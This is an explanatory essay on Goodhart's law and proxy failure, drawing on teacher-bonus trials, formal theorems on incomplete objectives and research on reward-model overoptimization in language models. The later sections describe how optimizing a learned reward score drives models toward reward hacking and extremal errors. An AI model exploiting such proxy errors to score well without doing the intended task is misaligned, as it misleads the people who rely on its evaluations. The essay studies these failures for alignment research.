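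In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt used two signs to look for cheating in the test records from 1993 to 2000. The first was a jump in a class's scores followed by a fall the next year, since real learning should mostly last. The second was an odd pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of difficult questions, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. An honest class can show either sign by chance, but will seldom show both. If 5 per cent of honest classes showed each sign and the two were unrelated, only one in 400 would show both.

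Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. This is a minimum because their method misses careful cheating, such as changing a few scattered answers. Fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how much cheating occurred, and it became more common in low-scoring classrooms after 1996.

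These estimates were based only on statistical patterns, but in 2002 the school system let the researchers check them by retesting about 120 classes under supervision. Classes they had suspected of cheating lost a large part of their earlier gains, while classes with large gains and no suspicious answers kept most of theirs. The second result shows that some of the teachers with the best results had earned them.

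The Chicago teachers who changed answer sheets corrupted the indicator itself, as in the first of Campbell's laws, whereas the Kenyan teachers were closer to the second. Even if the Chicago exam had measured learning perfectly, the answer sheets would still have been easy to change. Unlike the Kenyan study, the Chicago study was not a randomized experiment, and the threat of probation differs from a bonus. Other changes in the schools could explain part of the increase after 1996, but the retest leaves little doubt that teachers cheated.

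### Bonuses in India

Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman ran a larger trial in 500 rural government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, described in *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011). In 100 schools, picked at random, each teacher received a bonus based on their own pupils' improvement, and in another 100 the bonus depended on the whole school's average improvement. A further 100 carried on as before, and the remaining 200 received extra resources, such as a contract teacher or a cash grant. The bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in average scores beyond the first five, and the average bonus was about 3 per cent of a year's pay.

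After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead of those in the comparison schools in all four subjects.

| Subject | Did it count towards the bonus? | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | 0.27 |
| Language | Yes | 0.17 |
| Science | No | 0.11 |
| Social studies | No | 0.18 |

Scores rose in science and social studies, even though teachers weren't rewarded for them, and social studies gained as much as language. If teachers had taken time from these subjects to teach mathematics and language, the scores should have fallen. Pupils improved both on questions that resembled textbook exercises and on questions designed to test understanding. The bonus schools did better than schools that received extra resources of similar value, so money alone doesn't explain the gains.

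Individual and group bonuses worked about equally well in the first year, but after two years individual bonuses had raised scores by about 0.28 standard deviations and group bonuses by about 0.15. A later paper on the full five years, Muralidharan (2012), reported that children who had spent all of primary school under individual bonuses were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in language. They were also ahead by 0.52 in science and 0.30 in social studies, for which teachers received no bonuses. If these teachers had gradually learned to game the test, one would expect scores in the unrewarded subjects to fall behind over time, but they kept up.

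As in Kenya, the bonus did not change how often teachers were absent, which in India was about a quarter of the time. Teachers in the bonus schools said they set more homework, held extra classes and gave more practice tests. They may have exaggerated, but the results in India support their claims better than the results in Kenya would have.

### Why the results differ

The strength of the incentive could explain why the Kenyan gains were smaller, but not why they appeared on only one exam. A Kenyan teacher's own effort had only a small effect on the whole school's chance of a prize, whereas an Indian teacher with an individual bonus earned more for every improvement in the class.

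The exams probably account for more. Kenyan teachers knew the district exams and could prepare pupils for their format. In India an independent organization ran the tests, and many of the questions required children to understand the material, so teachers had fewer ways to raise scores without teaching. This fits the argument in *goodhart as epistemologist* that "teaching to the test" is a failure to test for the outcomes one wants. The essay gives the example of a thermostat, which measures and controls a room's temperature without making temperature a bad measure. But education has no equivalent of the room's temperature. A better exam can remove easy ways to raise the score, but even the Indian tests could not measure whether the children would do well as adults.

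Learning one subject may also have helped students with another. A child who has learned to read can understand the science textbook and the questions on the science test, so a bonus for language could raise science scores even if the teacher spent no more time on science. This is most likely in schools where many children can barely read, so the Indian results may not apply to schools where nearly all children read well.

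In Kenya, the unrewarded exam tested whether pupils had learned more than how to take the district exam. In India, the unrewarded tests covered other subjects, but the same organization designed and ran them, so some skill at taking that kind of test could have carried over. The questions on understanding make this unlikely to explain the whole gain. But neither trial measured curiosity or creative thinking, which opponents of teachers' bonuses were worried about.

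### Pressure on the proxy

John and colleagues propose a general account that covers teachers' pay along with addiction and peacocks' tails. A *regulator*, which can be a government or a population of peahens, rewards or selects *agents* according to a proxy. They argue that this creates pressure towards proxy failure if two conditions hold:

- The proxy has consequences for the agents. Many writers add that the pressure increases with the stakes.
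- There are ways to raise the proxy that don't serve the target, or ways to serve the target that don't raise the proxy.

Agents then look for the easiest way to raise the proxy, and that way often does nothing for the target. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi offered money for dead rats, and later for rat tails alone. Some people started rat farms, much as in the story of the cobra bounty. Rats without tails were soon running through the city, perhaps because the catchers wanted them to breed.

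If teachers try out methods at random and a school system keeps those whose pupils score highest, over the years it will end up with more teachers whose methods happen to raise scores, whether or not the pupils learn more. This can happen even if nobody intends to cheat. Braganza's *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* goes further, claiming that in any competitive social system people will come to treat the proxy as their goal.

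John and colleagues use "proxy failure" for any divergence between the proxy and the target, even a partial one, so the Kenyan prizes count as a failure although the pupils' other results got no worse. The claim that a pressure exists is also hard to test, because a proxy's failure counts as evidence of the pressure, while its success is explained by something resisting the pressure. John and colleagues acknowledge that their link between a system's complexity and proxy failure still needs rigorous testing, and that they have no formal model of the general mechanism. Holmström and Milgrom's model is narrower but easier to test, because it predicts what will happen to the unrewarded task from how effort moves between it and the rewarded one.

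### What limits the damage

John and colleagues stress that the pressure doesn't always make a proxy fail. Some proxies are so closely tied to the target that nobody can raise the proxy without raising the target too. Others can rise without the target and still be informative. If coaching adds ten points to every pupil's score, the scores no longer show how much pupils have learned since last year, but they still rank them correctly. A regulator may also be able to tolerate some loss of accuracy.

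The most general constraint that John and colleagues describe is selection acting on the regulator, the party that sets the measure. A company that rewards its sales staff for the number of telephone calls they make may get shorter calls and fewer sales. If profits fall far enough, the managers will change the measure or the company will go bankrupt. John and colleagues call this a *proxy cascade*, because a constraint at the top, such as the need to make a profit, limits how far the measures below it can go wrong. They think proxy failure lasts longer where this constraint is missing, and mention an apocryphal Soviet factory that made millions of flimsy nails when the authorities rewarded it for the number of nails, and one gigantic nail when they rewarded it for weight.

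A commentary published with their paper objects that they credit selection with too much. In markets as in nature, it argues, selection can discard a bad proxy or favour a good one that already exists, but it can't repair a proxy or create a new one. This seems right, and the two positions are largely compatible. Bankruptcies may remove companies that count telephone calls, but someone still has to think of a better measure.

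The more serious difficulty for schools is that competition removes a bad proxy only if it rewards the target, or at least something closer to the target than the proxy is. If parents choose schools by their published test scores, schools that are good at raising scores will attract more pupils, and competition will add to the pressure to raise scores. Companies face a milder version of this problem, since profit is itself a proxy for welfare. In a University of Bonn interview, *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), Braganza gives environmental damage as an example of what profit leaves out.

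Institutions may also keep a proxy they know is bad. Princeton University acted alone in trying to stop grade inflation, but other universities didn't follow, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it dropped the policy. As long as employers compare grades across universities, a university that marks honestly puts its graduates at a disadvantage.

A regulator can instead add measures, as Braganza recommends in the interview, especially if they capture different parts of the target. A trial in Rwanda by Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) based teachers' bonuses on their attendance, lesson preparation and conduct in class as well as on what their pupils learned. The scheme raised learning by 0.16 standard deviations in the second year. The trial didn't include a group whose bonuses depended on test scores alone, so it can't show whether the extra measures helped.

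New measures create new ways to game them, and regulators respond with more measures, a cycle John and colleagues call the *proxy treadmill*. Each round also takes up working time. Braganza's father, who worked in a hospital for many years, saw the share of administrators grow as the staff spent more of their day documenting their work and less treating patients.

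## Maximizing a measure that leaves out part of the value

In the multitask model, a bonus of a penny an hour was enough to make a teacher drop all untested work. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach much the same result with a more general model that has no wages or contracts. They built it to study what happens when people give a machine an incomplete goal. The mathematics doesn't require the agent to be a machine, and Neth uses it for any agent that maximizes a subset proxy.

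### A world with limited resources

In this model a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters, and each feature has a lowest possible value. Every state has a cost, which goes up whenever any feature goes up, and the agent can reach only states whose cost is within a limit. The target U rises with every feature, while the proxy S rises with only some of them and doesn't depend on the rest. The target, the proxy and the cost are all continuous, so a small enough change in a feature has only a small effect on them.

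The optimizer starts from the present state and moves through affordable states towards the highest possible S. The model doesn't specify its route.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends articles and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. U is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100 because users' attention and the space on the page are limited. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers' proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

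Suppose that no feature can fall below zero, and that the site starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6, so U is 16. At first the optimizer can raise revenue and engagement with spare resources. When these run out, it can raise them further only by lowering diversity and well-being. If it raises the two measured features equally and lowers the two omitted ones equally, it passes through the state with the highest U, where every feature is 5 and U is 20. It continues because S can still rise, and ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1, diversity and well-being at zero, and U at about 14.1.

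### Why every omitted feature falls to its minimum

The site's final state illustrates the theorem that, in any state where S is as high as possible, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value. To prove it, suppose that some state has the highest possible S but an omitted feature, such as well-being, is above its minimum.

1. Lower well-being slightly. S doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on well-being.
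2. The new state costs less than the old one, because the cost falls whenever any feature falls.
3. Use the savings to raise a measured feature, such as revenue. Since the cost is continuous, the agent can afford some increase, even if it is tiny.
4. S is now higher than before, so the original state did not have the highest possible S.

The optimizer makes this exchange however much well-being it gives up and however little revenue it gains.

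U does not appear in the proof, so, as Neth points out, the proof also covers correlated proxies. If the measured feature and the one the agent cares about compete for the same resources, maximizing the first will drive the second to its minimum. Neth offers this to explain why correlations tend to disappear under optimization pressure.

The second step is the most likely to fail in practice, because lowering an omitted feature doesn't always free resources. Sick people write fewer papers, so a department that maximizes its publication count has no reason to let its members become seriously ill, even though the count omits health. It would keep them only as healthy as the count requires, which may be less healthy than they would like. Improving a measured feature can also improve an omitted one. In the Indian trial of teachers' bonuses, better reading may have helped children with science,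 and teachers could not have gained time for reading lessons by undoing that benefit.

### Happiness and beauty

Neth's main example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. The target is U = x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit the agent to states where

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

U is highest when x and y are equal, so 2^x = 2^y = 10. Then x and y are each log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32, and U is about 6.64. If the agent can't measure beauty, it may maximize S = x instead. By the theorem, y ends at zero. Since 2⁰ = 1, this leaves 2^x = 19, so happiness and U both equal log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25.

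The agent loses 1.75 if it started from (3, 3), worth 6, but gains 0.25 if it started from (2, 2), worth 4. The following table shows the route from (3, 3) if the optimizer takes from beauty only when it has no other resources left.

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 3.75 | 2.71 | 6.46 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
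| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

U rises at first, returns to its starting value when happiness reaches 4, and then drops quickly. Once resources are exhausted, a small increase in happiness requires a decrease in beauty 2^(x−y) times as large. This ratio is 1 where the features are equal, 4 at (4, 2), and 19 at the end.

On a similar route from (2, 2), U rises from 4 to 6 and then falls to 4.25, so the agent ends slightly better off than it began.

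### When is the minimum bad?

The theorem establishes where the omitted features end up, but not whether that outcome is bad for the agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. For every number u, the feasible states worth at least u must form a compact set, meaning one that is bounded and includes its edge. Roughly, changing the state far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or bad. The condition does not refer to the features' lowest possible values.

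Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under this condition, maximizing an incomplete proxy eventually reduces U below any given level if some omitted feature can fall far enough. In the example, suppose that beauty could fall to −10 instead of stopping at zero. Maximizing happiness would then raise happiness by only another 0.07, to 4.32, and reduce U to −5.68.

Neth also gives an example without Compactness, in which the agent can reach any state with x + y ≤ 5, and U = x + 2y. Maximizing y does no harm here. If neither feature can fall below zero, the agent ends at (0, 5), the best state it can reach, where U = 10. If x could fall to −10, y would rise to 15 and U to 20, so a lower minimum would make the agent better off.

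The other proxy, x, fails for the same target, U. In a comment on the essay *All I know is Goodhart*, a reader imagines an agent that maximizes x because it has never seen y change and doesn't know that y matters. It can reach states with x + y ≤ 20 and starts at (2, 10), where U is 22. U rises to 30 when x reaches 10, then falls to 20 as x takes resources from y. The reader points out that even an agent that knew it had omitted one feature couldn't tell from this when to stop, because that depends on how much the feature matters and how many spare resources there are.

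Neth considers Compactness too weak because it shows only that maximizing the proxy would do harm if an omitted feature could fall far enough. The happiness example satisfies Compactness, yet an agent that starts at (2, 2) gains from maximizing the proxy, because beauty can't fall below zero.

Neth also considers the assumption too strong, because it excludes every target with a lower bound. If no state can be worth less than m, every feasible state is worth at least m. Ignoring the features' minimums, the feasible states extend downwards without limit, so they don't form a compact set. But proxy failure can occur even if things can't get infinitely bad. Neth replaces x + y with the function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 but ranks all the states in the same order. Maximizing happiness leads to the same state as before, which is still worse than (3, 3).

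### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth replaces Compactness with two conditions that refer to the features' real minimums.

*Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state where U is as high as possible, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximizing S drives all the omitted features to their minimums, so under Minimal Balance the agent always ends up with less U than it could have had. Neth compares the features to parties bargaining over a fixed budget, with the proxy representing only some of them. A good bargain would seldom leave the unrepresented parties with nothing.

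*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and the present state is better than every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum. Maximizing S leads to one of those states, so it results in proxy failure, in which the agent ends up worse off than if it had done nothing.

The happiness example satisfies Minimal Balance because beauty is 3.32 in the best state. Whether it satisfies Actual Balance depends on the starting state. U can't exceed 4.25 without beauty, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but fails at (2, 2).

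Minimal Balance can fail even when the omitted feature is valuable. In another of Neth's examples, the agent wants to maximize x + 2y and can only reach states where 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20. The feature x is good, but raising it lowers the achievable y so much that the best plan is to have no x and as much y as possible. An agent that maximizes y alone therefore gets the best possible result.

These conditions also assume less about measurement than Compactness does. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance requires only that states can be ranked as better or worse. Neither requires measuring how much better one state is than another.

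Actual Balance is nearly the conclusion itself, because it assumes that losing the omitted feature would make things worse than the status quo. The theorem adds only that maximizing the proxy will remove that feature. The argument therefore depends on how plausible the assumption is in each case. Neth defends it by arguing that the world is at least somewhat well-rounded and that there is some reason for how things are. This is the idea behind Chesterton's fence, the story of a reformer who should not remove a fence before finding out why someone built it. The defense is convincing for a department whose papers are already fairly original, but much less so for a school where hardly any child learns to read. Such a school may have little curiosity or creative thinking to lose, and drilling for a reading test could leave its pupils better off.

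### What a proxy loses, and when to pay for the target

Neth defines two kinds of proxy loss. Let s₀ be the present state, s* the state where S is highest, and U_max the highest attainable value of the target.

ideal proxy loss = U_max − U(s*)

actual proxy loss = U(s₀) − U(s*)

Ideal loss is how much worse maximizing the proxy is than maximizing the target, and actual loss is how much worse maximizing the proxy is than doing nothing. Ideal loss is at least as large as actual loss, because the best state is at least as good as the present one. Ideal loss is positive if Minimal Balance holds, and actual loss is positive if Actual Balance holds.

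In the happiness example, the ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25 ≈ 2.40 wherever the agent starts. The actual loss is 1.75 if the agent starts at (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, if it starts at (2, 2).

Now suppose the agent could find out how to maximize the target itself, at a cost c in the same units as U. It would end up with U_max − c if it paid, and with U(s*) if it used the proxy. Paying is at least as good as the proxy when

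U_max − c ≥ U(s*), or equivalently c ≤ ideal proxy loss.

This is Neth's rule. In the example, the agent should pay up to 2.40 to avoid having to maximize happiness alone.

The agent may also be able to leave things as they are, which the rule doesn't take into account. Suppose it starts at (3, 3) and c is 2. Paying yields 4.64 and using the proxy yields 4.25, but doing nothing yields 6. When doing nothing is an option, paying is worthwhile only if c is also no more than U_max − U(s₀), which is 0.64 from (3, 3). From (2, 2) it is 2.64, so the ideal loss of 2.40 remains the stricter limit. In general, the agent should pay at most the ideal loss minus any positive actual loss.

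An agent that can't evaluate the target usually can't calculate U_max either, so it can't apply the rule exactly. It would have to guess the ideal loss from experience, for instance by fully evaluating a few past decisions. Unlike the balance conditions, the rule also requires a scale for utility. On Neth's scale from 0 to 1, the ideal loss in the same example is only about 0.013, and the agent must convert c to that scale too.

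### A dilemma for applied decision theory

According to decision theory, people should maximize a utility function, but to do so they need to know which function to use. Neth distinguishes broad functions, which include the many things people care about, from narrow ones, which include only a few, such as money. People can't write down the broad ones, and maximizing the narrow ones eventually leads to proxy failure. Neth thinks this is a problem for any attempt to use maximization as a practical method, including cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible.

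People whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, including one that rules out cycles, behave as if they were maximizing a utility function, so a decision theorist might reply that nobody has to write one down. Neth answers that this provides very little guidance. A department that cares only about its publication count can satisfy every axiom.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, support the claim that broad functions are out of reach. They calculate the minimum information a designer would have to supply for a highly capable agent to do acceptably well by maximizing a fixed objective. This minimum is the product of a factor that grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer and 1/p, where p is the highest average chance that such an agent could bring about any particular outcome. For software that runs part of a business, they suggest that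 describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes in case some were unattainable.

The size of this minimum depends heavily on the inputs. If the acceptable score is 0.5 and maximizing an unrelated objective gives a baseline of 0.01, the first factor in their formula is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is hardly prohibitive. Their main result also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They extend it to groups of equally good outcomes, and argue that the requirement stays just as large if the outcomes in a group are always attainable or unattainable together. But the groups in people's values are often more convenient than that. Some future without a power cut is far easier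 to bring about than one particular future described in full detail.

There is also a middle course between broad and narrow functions, which is to include every feature and guess the weights. Suppose the agent in Neth's example can measure beauty after all, but gives happiness w times as much weight, when it should weight them equally. It maximizes S = wx + y, with these results:

| Weight on happiness | Happiness | Beauty | Target | Ideal proxy loss |
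|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 3.91 | 2.32 | 6.23 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 | 1.60 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 2.40 |

Even if the agent gives beauty three times the right weight, it loses less than a fifth of what it would lose by ignoring beauty. A weight of 19 or more is as bad as ignoring it.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general worst-case result in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They consider features with bounded values, and proxies that rise with every feature but may trade the features off wrongly. Such a proxy always leads towards states where no feature can rise without another falling, but for any of these states, however bad, some proxy of this kind leads to it. Rough weights worked well in the table because the exchange between happiness and beauty became steadily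 less favourable. Under a limit such as x + y ≤ 20, the rate never changes, so an agent that puts slightly too much weight on the wrong feature will put everything into it.

A proxy can be right about almost every state and still fail completely. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two switches, and therefore four possible settings. The proxy values three of them correctly but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide, so an optimizer will choose that setting. Cross and colleagues emphasize that they have shown only that such proxies exist, and have not estimated how likely anyone is to end up with one. The middle course therefore weakens Neth's dilemma without removing it, and only agents that can measure every feature that matters can take it.

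### The long run, full control and certainty

Neth acknowledges that his results concern only the long run. The theorem describes the state where S is highest but not how long the optimizer takes to get there, and U may rise in the meantime. When Kenyan schools competed for prizes, their pupils' scores on the unrewarded exam had not fallen after two years. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because offering modest prizes for two years is very far from maximizing a proxy. But a school system can't use the theorem to predict whether a bonus scheme will do harm within the next ten years.

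The model also assumes that the optimizer controls everything, but other people and events affect the omitted features and may keep them above their minimums. A head of department who wants only more papers may not be able to stop members from working on hard problems they find interesting. Neth warns against relying on these influences, since they can also make things worse.

Finally, the model contains no uncertainty. Neth sketches an extension that replaces each feature with its expected value, and the results carry over. But the extension leaves out the possibility that an agent cares about which features occur together. Suppose beauty is worth something only when people are happy enough to enjoy it. A coin toss between a world with both happiness and beauty and a world with neither is then better than a coin toss between a happy, ugly world and a beautiful, miserable one, even though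 expected happiness and expected beauty can be the same in both gambles.

Uncertainty about the target can make it reasonable to maximize the proxy. *All I know is Goodhart* writes the target as U = S + W, where S is the proxy and W is its error. Suppose the agent knows only that each possible error is as likely as its opposite. The errors then average to zero, so the expected value of U for every option is S. In the happiness example, this agent would have no idea whether beauty was good or bad, and would be right to ignore it.

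People usually know more than that. According to the essay, an agent that knows it would do worse by maximizing S than by following some default plan should no longer treat W and its opposite as equally likely, and should stop simply maximizing S. A reader objects that this may not help much, because the agent knows this about only one plan. It could switch to another plan with almost as high an S and make a similar mistake.

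### Changing the proxy over time

All these results are about a fixed proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied what happens if someone keeps changing it. They define the *sensitivity* of a feature as

sensitivity of feature i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is roughly how much U rises when the agent spends a little more on that feature. They propose that, at each step, the proxy should include only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, while the optimizer keeps all the others fixed. It then exchanges something that matters little at the moment for something that matters a lot.

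For the recommendation site, a feature's sensitivity rises as its value falls. Suppose the site starts with revenue at 1, engagement at 3, diversity at 9 and well-being at 3.

| Features in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 16.0 |
| Revenue and diversity | 6.4 | 3 | 6.4 | 3 | 18.8 |
| Engagement and revenue | 5 | 5 | 6.4 | 3 | 19.4 |
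| Well-being and diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20.0 |

Each proxy in the table includes at most two features, yet the site reaches the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the method converges to the maximum, given Compactness and some assumptions about the shape of U and the cost.

Keeping the omitted features fixed is enough to prevent most of the damage in Neth's example. An agent that starts at (3, 3) and may not reduce beauty can raise happiness to 3.58, which brings U to 6.58, 0.06 below the maximum. An agent that starts at (2, 2) would reach a U of 6.

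This is hard to carry out. The site's designers need to know the sensitivity of well-being at every step, but they left well-being out of their original proxy because it was so hard to measure. They also need to keep well-being constant when it isn't in the proxy. Neth objects that an agent able to measure all this might not need a proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a less demanding version, in which the proxy includes the features with the highest sensitivities and the optimizer may reduce the others. They assume that the optimizer never wastes resources, so it lowers an omitted feature only to raise a measured one. U then rises as long as the state stays close to what it was when people last chose the proxy. People therefore have to revise the proxy faster than the optimizer changes the world, and they still need to know which features currently matter most. Without the assumption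 about waste, they can rule out a loss only by switching the optimizer off immediately, because it might sacrifice any amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue.

Neth's objection is decisive for features that nobody can measure, but weaker for features that are expensive to measure, because the method needs new measurements only when the proxy changes. A school system can't afford to assess every pupil's curiosity every year, but it might assess a sample of schools every few years and change what it rewards if curiosity has declined. Using several proxies, which Neth also considers, can also help, but only if at least one of them responds to what the others leave out.

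## Stopping short of the maximum: satisficing, sampling and early stopping

Many agents can't measure often enough to change the proxy as conditions change, but they can keep the same proxy and pursue it less hard. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the target rose for a while before it fell, so an agent that stopped early enough would have done better. Whether stopping early works elsewhere depends on how the target changes as the proxy is optimized harder, which researchers have measured most carefully in language models.

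### Selecting text by a learned score

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, partly on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second neural network, called a *reward model*, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Its score is a proxy for their judgement.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens as selection by such a score becomes stronger. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion adjustable parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then selected answers by a smaller model's score and checked them against the gold model's scores.

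They applied pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes so that its answers score higher. To measure how far either method moves the answers from the original ones, they used relative entropy, K, which Ortega and colleagues also used to measure deliberation. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d = √K, and with the original model's gold score set to zero, the gold score followed these curves:

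best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how much the target gains at first, and β measures how quickly the gain wears off. Both depend on the reward model. Illustrative values for best-of-n are α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
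| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, picking the best of 147 answers by the proxy score gives the highest gold score on average. Beyond 147, the average gold score falls slowly, and the whole gain would disappear only at about 24 million answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size.

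Regressional failure with normally distributed errors can't explain the decline, because it shrinks the gain from selection without reversing it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure. For instance, if longer answers were better in all the comparisons a reward model learned from, the model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

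The gold model is only a proxy for people, so the experiment doesn't capture the gold model's own errors. The researchers also warn against extrapolating the curves to systems that can manipulate the score on purpose.

### What later experiments added

Some newer training methods use people's comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods as well, so they have the same problem even without an explicit score. In these tests GPT-4, another language model, judged the answers in place of a person. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent the decline either, and may have made it worse.

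Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how hard to optimize for a given amount of data. In their model, the true values of answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one question. With M comparisons and a limit K on relative entropy, the average gain in true value is at most

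σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit applies because an agent that stays close to its original behaviour can't select very strongly. The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the agent knows nothing about the rest. If σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 10,000, the data limit the gain to 3.26. Raising K above 5.3, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 550 answers, can't increase that limit. A hundred times as many comparisons would increase it only to 4.45.

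Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per question. The highest gold score grew roughly with √(log M), as predicted. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but M and √M fitted far worse. More data thus allow more optimization pressure, but with sharply diminishing returns.

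### How often the proxy makes large errors

As the threshold for a proxy score rises, the target can rise and then fall back, even if the proxy's errors are independent of the target. Suppose that one option in 10 is worth at least 1, one in 100 at least 2, one in 1,000 at least 3, and so on. Each option's score is its value plus an error, and the agent picks at random among the options whose scores reach the threshold. In one case, large errors are as rare as large values. In another, an error of at least k has a probability of 1/(k + 1)², so one option in 121 has an error of at least 10.

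| Score required | Average value if large errors are rare | Average value if large errors are common |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2.57 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 5.06 | 0.14 |

In the second case, only one option in ten billion is worth 10, so an option almost never scores that high because of its value. Nearly all the options that qualify have ordinary values and large errors, so raising the threshold eventually selects for little besides error.

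Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this can happen in general. They call an error *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the error is independent of the target and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the target's, the average target among the selected options returns to its ordinary level as the threshold rises. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential, the average keeps growing, provided the target has no upper limit. "Catastrophic" here means that the benefit of selection disappears, not that the target falls below its ordinary level.

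Developers often try to prevent such failures by penalizing relative entropy, which keeps a trained model close to the original. The penalty gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose that before training, a model produces a certain answer once in a million times, and that this answer is mistakenly scored at 10,000. Training the model to give it 1 per cent of the time raises the average score by 100, but the relative entropy, K, is only about 0.08, less than for choosing the better of two answers.

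Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers from a language model were roughly normally distributed, and those for random text were mostly similar. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but producing the best of it even 1 per cent of the time would have raised K by more than 13 and the average score by less than 0.03. These tests measured scores, which are easier to observe than errors, and the researchers expect that real errors are not independent of the target.

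### Errors that depend on the target

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimization is useless for the target, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines the case where the error and the target are related.

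If both are normally distributed around zero, with variances a for the target and b for the error and a covariance of c, then

E[U | S = s] = s · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

This reduces to the formula for regressional failure when c = 0. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the fraction is 0.67 if c = 0, 0.62 if c = 0.3 and 0.78 if c = −0.3. As long as the target varies more than the error, the fraction is positive and more pressure helps. The correlation between proxy and target among the selected options still approaches zero, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call the benign case. If the error varies more than the target, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so higher scores go with lower target values even though the error is not heavy-tailed.

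They also describe a case in which the target can't fall below zero and large errors occur mostly where the target is small. As the required score m rises, the average target falls toward zero roughly as 1/mᵏ, where a higher k means that large errors are rarer. The average is 1 before selection, and at m = 100 it is about one ten-thousandth if k = 2 and one millionth if k = 3. Rarer large errors make the outcome worse here because an option needs an even smaller target to have a large error. An agent therefore needs to know more than the size of the errors to judge how much selection pressure is safe.

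### Simon's search model

An agent can also demand less of the proxy by satisficing. In Simon's 1955 model, the aspiration level rises if good options prove easy to find and falls if they are hard to find.

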